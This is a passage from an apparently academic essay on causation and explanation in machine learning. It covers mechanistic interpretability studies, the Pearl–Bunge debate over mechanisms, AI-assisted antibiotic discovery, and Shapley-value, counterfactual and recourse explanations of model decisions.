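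Restricting the mapping assumes something about how networks store information, and researchers have found features that do not seem to be stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues compare this with the older dispute about probes, in which nobody found a principled way to decide how powerful a probe should be. The problem is less serious for the mark unit in the small classifier, because swapping its activity requires no mapping. A researcher who needs a large trained mapping to find a feature should at least report how well the same mapping does on a network with random parameters.

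### Several explanations that pass

Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every part. A network could compute exclusive or by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

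The study first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers when the rest is removed. It found 85, and each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. It then took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the swapping test perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total. With five neurons per hidden layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to a point.

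These are toy networks, and some of the circuits may differ only in neurons that have little effect. But Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit did not solve the problem in their experiments, and they ask why one explanation should be rejected in favor of a quite different one just because the first involves one more neuron.

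This differs from the uncertainty in Pearl's hierarchy theorem. Someone who has only hospital records doesn't know what an intervention would do. Méloux and colleagues could carry out any intervention they liked on their networks, but still couldn't tell which simple algorithm best summarised the results. This objection doesn't apply to statements about particular interventions. Stamping the mark on a healthy patient's film changes the label, whichever algorithm one uses to describe the steps in between.

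Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations of a network may be acceptable if each allows people to predict and control it. They suggest that people who think an explanation should be unique use stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

A model that predicts accurately enough might come to contain the causes of what it predicts, whether or not anyone can find them. Physics is a good place to test this because researchers can generate the data from a known law. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting their suns, and trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on ten million sequences of positions. The transformer predicted the next positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

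The planets moved as they did because of gravity, which pulls a planet and its sun together with the force

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the model had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the forces. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. In five different samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them the force depended on a single mass and not on the distance at all. As a check, they applied the procedure to a model that received the true masses, relative positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time.

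In another test, the transformer was trained further on 100 small artificial tasks whose answers depended on the same masses, positions and velocities. If it generalised in Newton's terms, it should have given similar answers for systems in similar states. But it often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

The transformer predicts sequences and is not a classifier, so the result does not transfer directly to a model that reads chest films. Because the further training changed the transformer's parameters, the tests show how it generalised to new tasks, and some feature related to force could have been present without guiding that generalisation. But for classifiers too, near-perfect predictions on new cases do not guarantee that a model has learned the law behind them, even when the law is short and accounts for all the data. The transformer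 may well meet Freeborn's criteria for understanding where the planets will be.

Training rewards a model for keeping only what its task requires. Vafa and colleagues saw this when they took models trained to predict Othello moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Training likewise does not reward a chest-film classifier for distinguishing two lung processes that produce the same patch and usually have the same label.

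This is also relevant to Beisbart's suggestion that success over an extremely broad range of cases might justify inferring that a network tracks laws or causes. The transformer succeeded on a very wide range of solar systems, but only at predicting positions. To support Beisbart's inference, the range would have to include different kinds of task as well as more cases of the same kind. Pablo Lemos and colleagues did recover the law of gravitation with a network, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into it.

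### What analysing a classifier can reveal about patients

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what could be learned from a perfect model. The best possible classifier under the usual loss gives the true probability of each label for every input, P(Y | X). A real classifier only approximates this, so researchers can answer a question about the phenomenon by analysing it only if they could work out the answer from the perfect model and whatever else they know about how the data are distributed.

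Their example is the network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades from many facts about them. Suppose a researcher wants to know the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. Write m(X) for the perfect model's prediction from all the facts X, and X_p for the Portuguese grade. Then

E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]

so the researcher can take pupils with that Portuguese grade and average the predictions for them. The actual network suggests that mathematics grades depend strongly on Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17 on a 20-point scale. Outside that range there are few pupils, and the uncertainty is large. Some of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of pupils over whom one averages, but most of it arises because the network is not the perfect model.

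This averaging uses realistic cases, which matters if the aim is to learn about pupils or patients. Someone checking a classifier for faults can reasonably stamp hospital A's mark on a film from hospital B and see whether the label changes. But no patient at hospital B has such a film, so we learn only about the classifier.

Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn much by interpreting a network's individual parts. They show a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and they cite studies in which changing a unit linked to some concept did not have the expected effect on the prediction. The ski-resort experiment suggests that their view is too pessimistic for some networks, and researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by looking for patterns across many units.

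But their argument about causes does not depend on this. A network computes its internal features from the input by a fixed formula, so any association between a feature and the label is already an association in the data. The network's parameters come from the training data and some random numbers. In the hospital example, hospital A is a cause of the disease if it infects its patients, but not if it only admits people who are already sick. The classifier has the same mark unit in both cases, so every probe, ablation and swap gives the same result.

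Causal knowledge from outside the classifier can fill the gap. Suppose researchers average a classifier's predictions over all patients while setting one input feature to the same value for everyone. This average, called partial dependence, is

Σ_z m(x, z) P(z)

where x is the chosen value and z stands for the other input features. If m(x, z) equals P(y | x, z), this is Pearl's adjustment formula. In the clinic where doctors gave a drug mostly to patients with hypertension, a perfect classifier would predict survival from the drug and hypertension. Averaging its predictions over all patients, with the drug set to "yes" for each, would give the correct survival rate if everyone took the drug. It would be correct only because hypertension accounts for all the misleading association between the drug and survival, and nothing in the classifier could have told the researchers that.

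Freiesleben and colleagues mention two other cases in which analysing a model can reveal causal effects. In the first, the input features cause the label and do not affect each other. A chest film does not meet this condition, because the disease causes the opacity. In the second, researchers train a model on data that include interventions, using a method such as invariant risk minimisation, and the model still predicts accurately when someone intervenes. The effect that the analysis finds an intervention to have on the model's predictions then holds for the phenomenon too. However, it is hard to tell whether a model is of this kind.

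## Whether a causal explanation must include a mechanism

Pearl and Bunge both deny that associations explain anything, but they disagree about whether knowing the effects of interventions is enough for an explanation. Suppose researchers had a model that correctly predicted the effect of every intervention on some disease. Pearl would say that they knew what causes it, while Bunge would say that they had an excellent description but no explanation until someone showed what happens in the body between the cause and the illness.

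### Equations and processes

Pearl also speaks of mechanisms, but he gives that name to each equation in a structural causal model, whatever connects its two sides. Take an antibiotic D and the growth G of a colony of bacteria:

G ← 0 if D = 1, otherwise U

where U is how much the colony would grow untreated. This equation answers questions about interventions and also counterfactual ones, such as whether a treated colony would have grown without the drug. Both penicillin and streptomycin can satisfy it. Penicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, while streptomycin disrupts the way they make proteins. Bunge, for whom a mechanism is a process in a concrete system, would say that the equation covers two mechanisms and describes neither.

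Pearl can answer by adding variables, such as one between D and G for the state of the cell wall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a standard for when such a model describes a mechanism. Its variables must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real system, and the dependencies among them to causal relations in that system. The model need not include every detail. Pearl's models can meet this standard, but his theory does not require them to, and the one-line equation above is already a complete structural causal model.

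The encyclopedia also distinguishes two kinds of causal explanation, following Salmon. An etiological explanation gives the history of an event, and a constitutive one describes its inner workings. When a balloon expands, the etiological explanation is that someone heated it, and the constitutive one is that faster molecules hit its walls harder. An etiological explanation may need only one factor that made a difference, so on this view Pearl's kind of knowledge can explain why something happened without describing any process.

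Bunge would not accept heating as a proper explanation, but his demand for a mechanism cannot always be met. A fundamental causal relation by definition has no mechanism beneath it, so an explanation that traces a process down to such relations must accept them without one.

He also needs something like Pearl's interventions to tell which of the many processes in an infected lung produce the light patch on the film. The encyclopedia describes a recent proposal that a part belongs to a mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output. Researchers test this by interfering with the part and watching the result. One can therefore know that X makes a difference to Y without knowing the mechanism, but identifying the mechanism seems to require knowing what makes a difference to what.

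### Smoking and lung cancer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses smoking as an example of a cause that explains its effect even when nobody describes the steps between them. In 1964, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, relying heavily on comparisons between smokers and non-smokers. At the time, nobody could say which genetic changes turned a smoker's lung cell into a tumour.

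On Bunge's strict view, "he got lung cancer because he smoked" was a black-box statement in 1964. This seems too harsh, since the statement correctly identified the cause of the illness and implied that fewer people would fall ill if fewer smoked. But later research added to it by showing that chemicals in smoke damage the DNA of lung cells, and that some of the resulting mutations let a cell divide without control. Someone who knows this can expect other sources of the same chemicals to be dangerous. They can also explain why a former smoker's risk stays raised for years, since the mutations remain.

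Partial knowledge of a mechanism can be useful within Pearl's own theory. Suppose that there is a gene behind both smoking and cancer, as Fisher proposed, and nobody can measure it, but that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. If nothing else unrecorded interferes, Pearl's "front-door" formula gives the effect of smoking from ordinary records:

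P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

Here x is smoking, m is tar and y is cancer, while x′ stands for each smoking habit in turn. The formula combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer among people with the same smoking habits.

In an invented population, half the people smoke, and 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs. These are the shares who get cancer:

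| | Tar | No tar |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 21% | 11% |
| Non-smokers | 13% | 3% |

In the records, 20% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers get cancer. Averaged over smokers and non-smokers, the risk is 17% with tar and 7% without. If everyone smoked, 90% would have tar, and the risk would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 7% = 16%. If nobody smoked, it would be 8%. Smoking therefore adds 8 percentage points, half the 16-point gap in the records, and the gene accounts for the rest.

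The assumptions about tar are claims about how smoking causes cancer, and they cannot be inferred from the records. But they concern only the causal path from smoking to cancer. Tar is a yes-or-no variable here, and someone with no idea what tar does to a cell could use the formula equally well.

### Three antibiotics

Drug research now often combines predictive models with experiments. An early success was the antibiotic halicin, which the microbiologist Jonathan Stokes worked on at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nature's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* describes the model behind it, a neural network that linked molecular features, such as bond types, to whether a molecule stops *E. coli* from growing. According to *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics*, the team trained the network on 2,335 molecules and published the results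 in 2020. The network identified halicin, an existing compound that blocks a human enzyme. Halicin killed bacteria in the laboratory and worked against two dangerous species in mice.

Unlike the pneumonia records, these training data came from interventions. Somebody had added each molecule to bacteria and measured their growth, so the network learned to predict how the bacteria would grow if someone added a new molecule. But the labels recorded only growth, so they could not show how any molecule worked. Halicin turned out to work in an unusual way. *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs* reports that it destroys the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane.

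The data did not show which features of a molecule affect bacteria. Molecules that share one type of bond tend to share other features, and testing whole molecules does not vary these features one at a time. The network could therefore have classified halicin correctly while relying on a feature that has no effect on bacteria.

Stokes's group found a second antibiotic, abaucin, with another classifier in 2023. Stokes, by then at McMaster University in Canada, found a third, enterololin, in 2025 or shortly before, but by an ordinary laboratory screen of some 10,000 compounds. The target was a strain of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. To find out how the compound worked, the team then used DiffDock, a machine-learning model from MIT that predicts how a small molecule will fit into a protein.

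According to ContagionLive's *AI Predicts Mechanism of Investigational Antibiotic for Crohn's Disease* (2025), researchers had read about similar molecules and guessed that the antibiotic enterololin blocks a group of proteins called LolCDE. They then used the model DiffDock to explore the guess. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same order of events and adds that the most likely binding site was in LolE, one of the proteins in the group. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that DiffDock predicted within minutes that enterololin binds to LolCDE, which makes it sound as if the model proposed the target unaided.

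The researchers tested the docking prediction by intervening on living bacteria. They exposed *E. coli* to the drug until resistant mutants appeared, and found that the mutants had changes in LolC or LolE. Changes in those proteins would not be expected to protect the bacteria if the drug killed by an unrelated route. The team also used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the predicted target, and measured which genes became more or less active when the drug was present. The results of these experiments were further evidence that the drug acts on LolCDE.

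The mechanism is what happens inside the bacterium. *E. coli* has two membranes, and LolCDE sits in the inner one. It extracts lipoproteins, which are proteins with fatty attachments, and passes them to a carrier that takes them to the outer membrane. When a drug blocks LolCDE, the outer membrane lacks parts it needs, and lipoproteins build up in the inner one, which can itself kill the cell. DiffDock predicted one step in this process, the drug's binding to LolCDE, and the rest came from decades of bacteriology.

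Dillon (2025), in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, reports that the study of enterololin's mechanism took six months and cost $60,000, while such studies can take two years and cost about $2 million. The prediction was therefore valuable, though Stokes stressed that his laboratory still had to do the usual experiments. Enterololin has not yet reached human trials, and according to *Nature*, no antibiotic found with AI had become a drug that helps patients as of 2026.

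Knowing enterololin's mechanism also helps explain which bacteria it works against. Gartrell and colleagues report that 16 micrograms per millilitre stopped *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, whose LolCDE closely resembles that of *E. coli*. *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which has a single protein, LolF, in place of LolC and LolE, withstood far more. *Serratia marcescens* belongs to a different family from *E. coli* but has LolCDE, and the drug had a moderate effect on it. Gartrell and colleagues conclude that the drug's range probably depends on how similar a species' target is to that of *E. coli*, though they cannot yet explain all the differences. Someone who knew only that enterololin kills *E. coli* would have had to test each species without knowing what to expect.

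### Whether medicine needs both kinds of evidence

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a cause in medicine typically takes two kinds of evidence. One shows that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect, and the other shows how it produces the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the discovery that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers. Statistics linked the bacterium to ulcers, but researchers also had to explain how it could survive in the stomach's acid. (It makes ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.)

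Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually rank randomised trials well above evidence about mechanisms, for good reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. A plausible mechanism can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. When researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

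Smoking seems to be another counterexample to the thesis, but a less clear one, because there was some evidence of a mechanism before 1964. In the 1950s, experimenters produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin.

Defenders of the thesis have refined it by separating the method that yields the evidence from what the evidence is about. A trial is a method for detecting differences, but its result may also be evidence that some mechanism exists. The aspirin example is consistent with this version, but only because the version requires so little. Anyone who thinks drugs act through processes in the body will take a good trial as evidence that such a process exists. If the thesis instead requires evidence of what the process is, the aspirin example refutes it as a general rule.

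Evidence about mechanisms is harder to replace when someone wants to apply a result elsewhere. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a circle that researchers face when they move from mice to people. They need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but it seems they could know this only if they already knew what the drug does in people. Steel proposes comparing the mechanism in mice and people at the stages where a difference is most likely to matter. For enterololin, researchers could check whether the bacteria in patients' guts have LolCDE before giving anyone the drug.

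### Whether a trained network has a mechanism

Philosophers also disagree about whether one can explain a neural network by its mechanism. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a complex network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform them, and then trying to rebuild those parts.

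Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah and colleagues found units that respond to curves and traced their inputs back through the earlier layers. Some units detect small patches of striped texture, later ones combine these into lines and early curves, and others combine those into full curves. The network uses about 50,000 parameters to carry out this algorithm, which a few sentences can describe. To check that the units did not merely recognise certain curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same algorithm, and it responded to images much as the original did.

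The hand-built network is strong evidence that the scheme can work, but weaker evidence that no other description would fit equally well, since Méloux and colleagues found many working explanations of even a tiny network. Kästner and Crook accept that networks may be only partly divisible into parts with separate functions, but they are more hopeful about networks than they would be about brains, because researchers can read every weight in a network and repeat any experiment exactly.

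Knowing a mechanism can have practical uses. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone". Researchers explained this error by finding units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Páez denies that such explanations are mechanistic in the usual philosophical sense. He is replying to Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who hold that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to networks of any complexity. Under Hempel's account, they would treat a network's weights as the laws from which its output follows. Páez seems right to object that Hempel's laws had to be general, whereas a list of weights consists of particular facts about one network.

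He also objects that nobody can verify the weights, partly because many different settings could fit the data equally well. That is a reason nobody can work out the weights from the data, but someone who has the trained network can still read them. A company may keep them from everyone else.

Páez objects to mechanistic explanations of networks because what passes from one unit to the next is a number, and he calls talk of causes inside a network "purely analogical". Bunge, who did not count algorithms as mechanisms, would presumably agree. A running program is also a physical process, and Páez accepts that the hardware works causally. But he says that no one can match the hardware's events to the mathematical operations, and that each run may use different parts of the computer.

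An explanation that refers to a network's units can describe a physical mechanism. Engineers design computers so that particular electrical states stand for particular numbers, and programmers routinely read and change those numbers. When a researcher sets a unit's activity to zero, electrical states in the computer change, and the word on the screen may change as a result. The fact that another run uses different memory cells doesn't rule out a common mechanism, since pneumonia also affects different cells in each patient and doctors still describe a mechanism common to all of them.

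Rabiza defends a similar position. He treats the units of a network as abstractions from parts of the hardware, and calls a description of the network a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out some physical details. Those details matter in some cases, for example when a processor is too slow for a self-driving car, but they usually make no difference to why the network assigned a label.

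Bunge is therefore right that the formula is not a mechanism, although a computer that runs it contains one. His account still fits networks awkwardly, because two computers with different chips can run the same network and give the same label for what seems to be the same reason. That reason lies in how the calculations depend on each other, which Pearl's theory describes directly. Páez thinks a counterfactual theory of explanation would suit networks better than a mechanistic one, though he sees problems with the counterfactual theory too.

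### From the network to the disease

Kästner and Crook expect that uncovering the structure of trained networks will increasingly help science. They note that when a network predicts a phenomenon without helping anyone understand it, philosophers usually blame the network's hidden structure. Uncovering that structure would remove the obstacle, but it would not by itself explain the phenomenon. For example, the study of InceptionV1 shows how the network detects curves, but it does not explain why a seashell is curved.

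Likewise, with enough effort, engineers could trace how the classifier that relies on hospital A's mark processes a film, from the light pixel, through the changes in the computer's memory, to the word "sick" on the screen. Bunge and Pearl would both accept this as an explanation of the label, but not of the patient's illness.

Examining how a network works internally can still suggest what to investigate. If researchers did this with the classifier used to find halicin, they might discover that a certain ring of atoms raises a molecule's score. That would give them a hypothesis about bacteria, much like the guess about LolCDE that the enterololin team took from the literature. To test it, chemists would have to make molecules with and without the ring and add them to bacteria. If the ring made a difference, they would still have to find out what it does inside the cell.

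## Explaining a machine-learned decision to the person it affects

A patient whose film a classifier labels "sick", or a loan applicant whom a bank turns down, usually gets a few lines of explanation, while researchers can spend months tracing how a network processes an image. What the explanation needs to contain depends on what the person wants to do with it. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what they could change to get a better one. These aims all concern the decision, but the patient may also want to know why they are ill and what would cure them.

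### Dividing the credit among input features

A common kind of explanation, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. Many methods use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. One starts with the model's average output, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes with each. The change can depend on the order, so the Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all possible orders:

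φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, S ranges over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The values add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Even so, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, researchers have ended up with many different Shapley values for the same prediction. The formula leaves open how to compute v(S). A classifier cannot run on half of its inputs, so something has to stand in for the missing ones. The interventional method takes them from all cases, whatever the known features are:

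v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The conditional method takes them only from cases that share the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

For the films from hospitals A and B, consider a classifier that outputs 1 if the film has hospital A's mark and 0 if it does not. Suppose a patient's film has both the mark and an opacity. The two methods then give these expected outputs:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
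|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mark | 1 | 1 |
| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Mark and opacity | 1 | 1 |

They differ only when the opacity is known and the mark is not. Half of all films have the mark, but 74% of films with an opacity do, because sick patients are more likely both to have an opacity and to go to hospital A. With two features there are two orders to average over. The interventional values are

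mark: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

opacity: ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

and the conditional values are

mark: ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.74)] = 0.38

opacity: ½[(0.74 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.12

The conditional method credits the opacity even though the classifier never uses it. The arithmetic is correct, but the two methods measure different things. Interventional values measure how much the output depends on what someone feeds into the program, while conditional values measure how much each feature would help an observer guess the output. Someone who learns that a film has an opacity has good reason to expect the classifier to output 1.

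Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional method is right for explaining a model. They were responding to SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values. Its inventors had justified it with the conditional method but used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation, which Janzing and colleagues thought made the results worse. In their simplest example, two features are always equal and the model copies the first. For an input of 1, the conditional method gives each feature 0.25, though the model ignores the second.

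The argument for interventional Shapley values distinguishes a feature of the real object from the number entered for it in the program. A patient's opacity and the hospital's mark may have a common cause, but a user can change the number for one and leave the other alone. The inputs cause the output, and we can work out their effects without knowing how the real features are related. An interventional Shapley value therefore describes causation in Pearl's sense, but only within the program.

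*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes drawbacks of both methods. The conditional method requires an additional model of how the features vary together, which may be wrong. The interventional method can combine values that never occur together, such as an adult's height and a baby's weight, and a model's output for such inputs may be erratic.

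### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on what the explanation is for. For their first test, they trained a model on records from LendingClub, a lending website, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, then changed the top ten one by one to the average for all applicants. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. The conditional ranking placed some features near the top that were correlated with the important ones but had little effect on the model.

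This is good evidence that interventional values help people who want to change the model's output. Chen and colleagues changed numbers in a file, so the test didn't measure whether anyone became more likely to repay a loan.

Their second test favoured the conditional method. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with a blood cancer, picked 40 genes at random, and generated an artificial drug response by summing the activity of those 40 and adding noise. They then trained a model that tends to use only a few features from any correlated group. Such a model can easily ignore a gene that matters and use one correlated with it instead. The conditional method divides importance among correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes used to generate the response.

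That result depends on how Chen and colleagues generated the response. No unrecorded factor affected both the genes and the response, so a gene that predicted the response either caused it or was correlated with a gene that did. In the hospital example, the disease produces both features, so no way of dividing the credit between them would identify a cause of the disease. "True to the data" therefore means true to the associations in the data. The advantage may also have come partly from the choice of model. Chen and colleagues report that a different model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes during training, accounted for the correlations without the conditional method.

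Conditional values can still be useful to people affected by a decision. Chen and colleagues trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, without using body mass index as an input. The interventional method gave body mass index no credit, but the conditional method gave it some because the model used correlated features such as waist size. A bank that removes race from its inputs may still rely on it through correlated features. An applicant shown only interventional values would see a correct but potentially misleading zero for race. *Null importance* (2026) observes that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on the choice of v(S).

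Other attribution methods involve similar choices, such as which baseline to compare a case with. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the assumptions behind it.

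### When one feature causes another

The interventional method treats the inputs as if nothing linked them in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that people do not think about causes this way. They define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention now happens in the world. If one feature causes another, setting the first also changes the second.

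In one example used to illustrate causal Shapley values, a model receives the season and the temperature but uses only the temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it predicts ten more rentals for each degree above the yearly average of 11 degrees. On a day at 13 degrees, it predicts 20 more rentals than average. The ordinary interventional method attributes all 20 to the temperature, whether the day is in winter or autumn. But if winter days are normally eight degrees below the yearly average, 13 degrees is ten degrees above normal for winter. Causal Shapley values then attribute −40 rentals to the season and +60 to the temperature. In an autumn whose normal temperature equals the yearly average, they attribute 0 to the season and +20 to the temperature.

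These values require causal knowledge. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal structures that could have produced the same data, including one in which the season affects the temperature and one in which a third factor affects both features. The correct values differ between these structures, so the data alone cannot determine them. In the hospital example, causal Shapley values agree with the interventional ones, 0.5 for the mark and 0 for the opacity, because producing an opacity in someone's lung would not print a mark on the film.

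Even these values explain only the prediction. The mark gets 0.5 although it has no effect on anyone's health. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) identifies this as a general problem, since both ordinary and causal Shapley values can credit variables that play no causal role in the target. *CAS* (2026) therefore proposes dividing up the difference between the outcomes that two interventions would produce, instead of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. Calculating this from records requires the usual assumptions of causal inference.

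### The smallest change that flips the decision

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case in which the decision would have been different. Their method searches for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the person's actual data and y′ is the output they want. The first term penalises an input that fails to produce that output, and the method raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term is the distance between the two inputs:

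d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ measures how much feature k typically varies from person to person, so a given change in a feature counts for less if people differ widely in it.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, gives the example of Sara, who is 25, earns 60,000 a year and has savings of 20,000. A bank's model rejects her loan application. It would have accepted her if she had earned 4,000 more, had 4,000 more in savings, or been six years younger. If income typically varies by 20,000 and savings by 10,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives a distance of 0.2 for income and 0.4 for savings, so the change in income is closer.

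For the film with the mark and the opacity, the smallest change that makes the classifier output 0 is to erase the mark. But 97% of the patients with such films are sick, and erasing the mark does not affect their illness.

Baron concludes that a counterfactual explanation always gives at least some causal information about the model. He uses a definition from the philosopher James Woodward, which is close to Pearl's account. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. If changing Sara's income alone flips the decision, her income satisfies the definition. If several features have to change together, one can treat them as a single variable, which then satisfies it.

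A counterfactual explanation may omit some of the factors that affected a decision. Suppose that a change in Alex's income would flip the bank's decision, and so would a change in his recorded race. The method reports only the closest change, so Alex may be told about his income but not his race. A dishonest bank could ensure this by defining distance so that any change of race counts as very large. Some methods also exclude changes that a person cannot make, which will tend to leave out race and sex even when the model uses them. Alex could then follow the advice about his income, but he would lack the fact he needed to contest the decision.

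Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of all the causes of the decision and one of practical changes. The full list of causes would go into a searchable database, but he admits that nobody has shown that this list can be computed. Just 20 features form 1,048,575 possible groups of features to test, and a film has thousands of pixels.

Baron's test also needs a correction. In the mark classifier, changing the mark and the opacity together flips the label, so the pair counts as a cause. Baron says that a feature that is not a cause by itself is part of one if it belongs to a group that is a cause. The opacity would therefore appear on the list, although the classifier ignores it. The test can avoid this by counting a group as a cause only if no smaller group within it would flip the label.

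### What to do after a refusal

Recourse means the actions by which a person could reverse an unfavourable decision. Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera argued in 2021 that a counterfactual explanation is a poor guide to recourse, because acting on one feature in the world may change others. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, adapts their example. A bank grants a loan if

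income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and a customer's savings depend on their income and their initial deposit:

savings = 0.3 × income + deposit

An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 scores only 200,000. If the savings stayed the same, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income also increases savings, so just over 85,000 is enough. The bank knows its rule exactly, but it cannot give the applicant the lower figure without knowing how its customers' savings respond to their income.

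Ignoring causes can also lead to useless advice. Suppose all customers with savings above a million rent a safety deposit box, and nobody else does. A model might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. This is true, but an applicant who rents a box because the bank recommended it will not get a loan as a result.

Beckers adds that an explanation should state which features the person must leave alone. An applicant told that an income of 90,000 would be enough might get a raise and spend the extra money. With savings still at 25,000, the score would be 215,000, and the bank would refuse again. The advice should have included the condition that savings still rise with income as before.

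He defines three kinds of causal explanation. A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the decision as long as nobody interferes with certain other variables. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different decision. An actual cause is, roughly, part of a sufficient explanation that another value could not replace without making the explanation worse. For instance, an applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000 would have got the loan with no income at all, since the deposit alone gives a score of 250,000. The income is therefore not a counterfactual explanation of the approval. But an income of 250,000 would have been enough even if the applicant had spent all their savings, while an income of 200,000 would not. This is useful for someone thinking of changing jobs and using up their savings.

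The distinction also matters for contesting a decision. Suppose a company hires an applicant only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to all religious applicants and Cindy objects to all the others. A religious applicant would have been rejected even if they were not religious, so religion made no difference by a counterfactual test. On Beckers's definition, however, religion was an actual cause of the rejection, because it led Billy to object. This seems right, and the applicant would have good reason to complain.

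Beckers proves that the differences between his kinds of causal explanation largely disappear if no input feature affects another. Many methods for finding recourse assume this, but it is rarely true of facts about people. His own account assumes a complete causal model without randomness, and he acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain.

### Changing the decision or improving the outcome

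In the loan example, the applicant wants the bank's approval. Gunnar König and colleagues distinguish approval from improvement, a change in the real outcome the model is supposed to predict. For a loan, that outcome is whether the applicant repays it.

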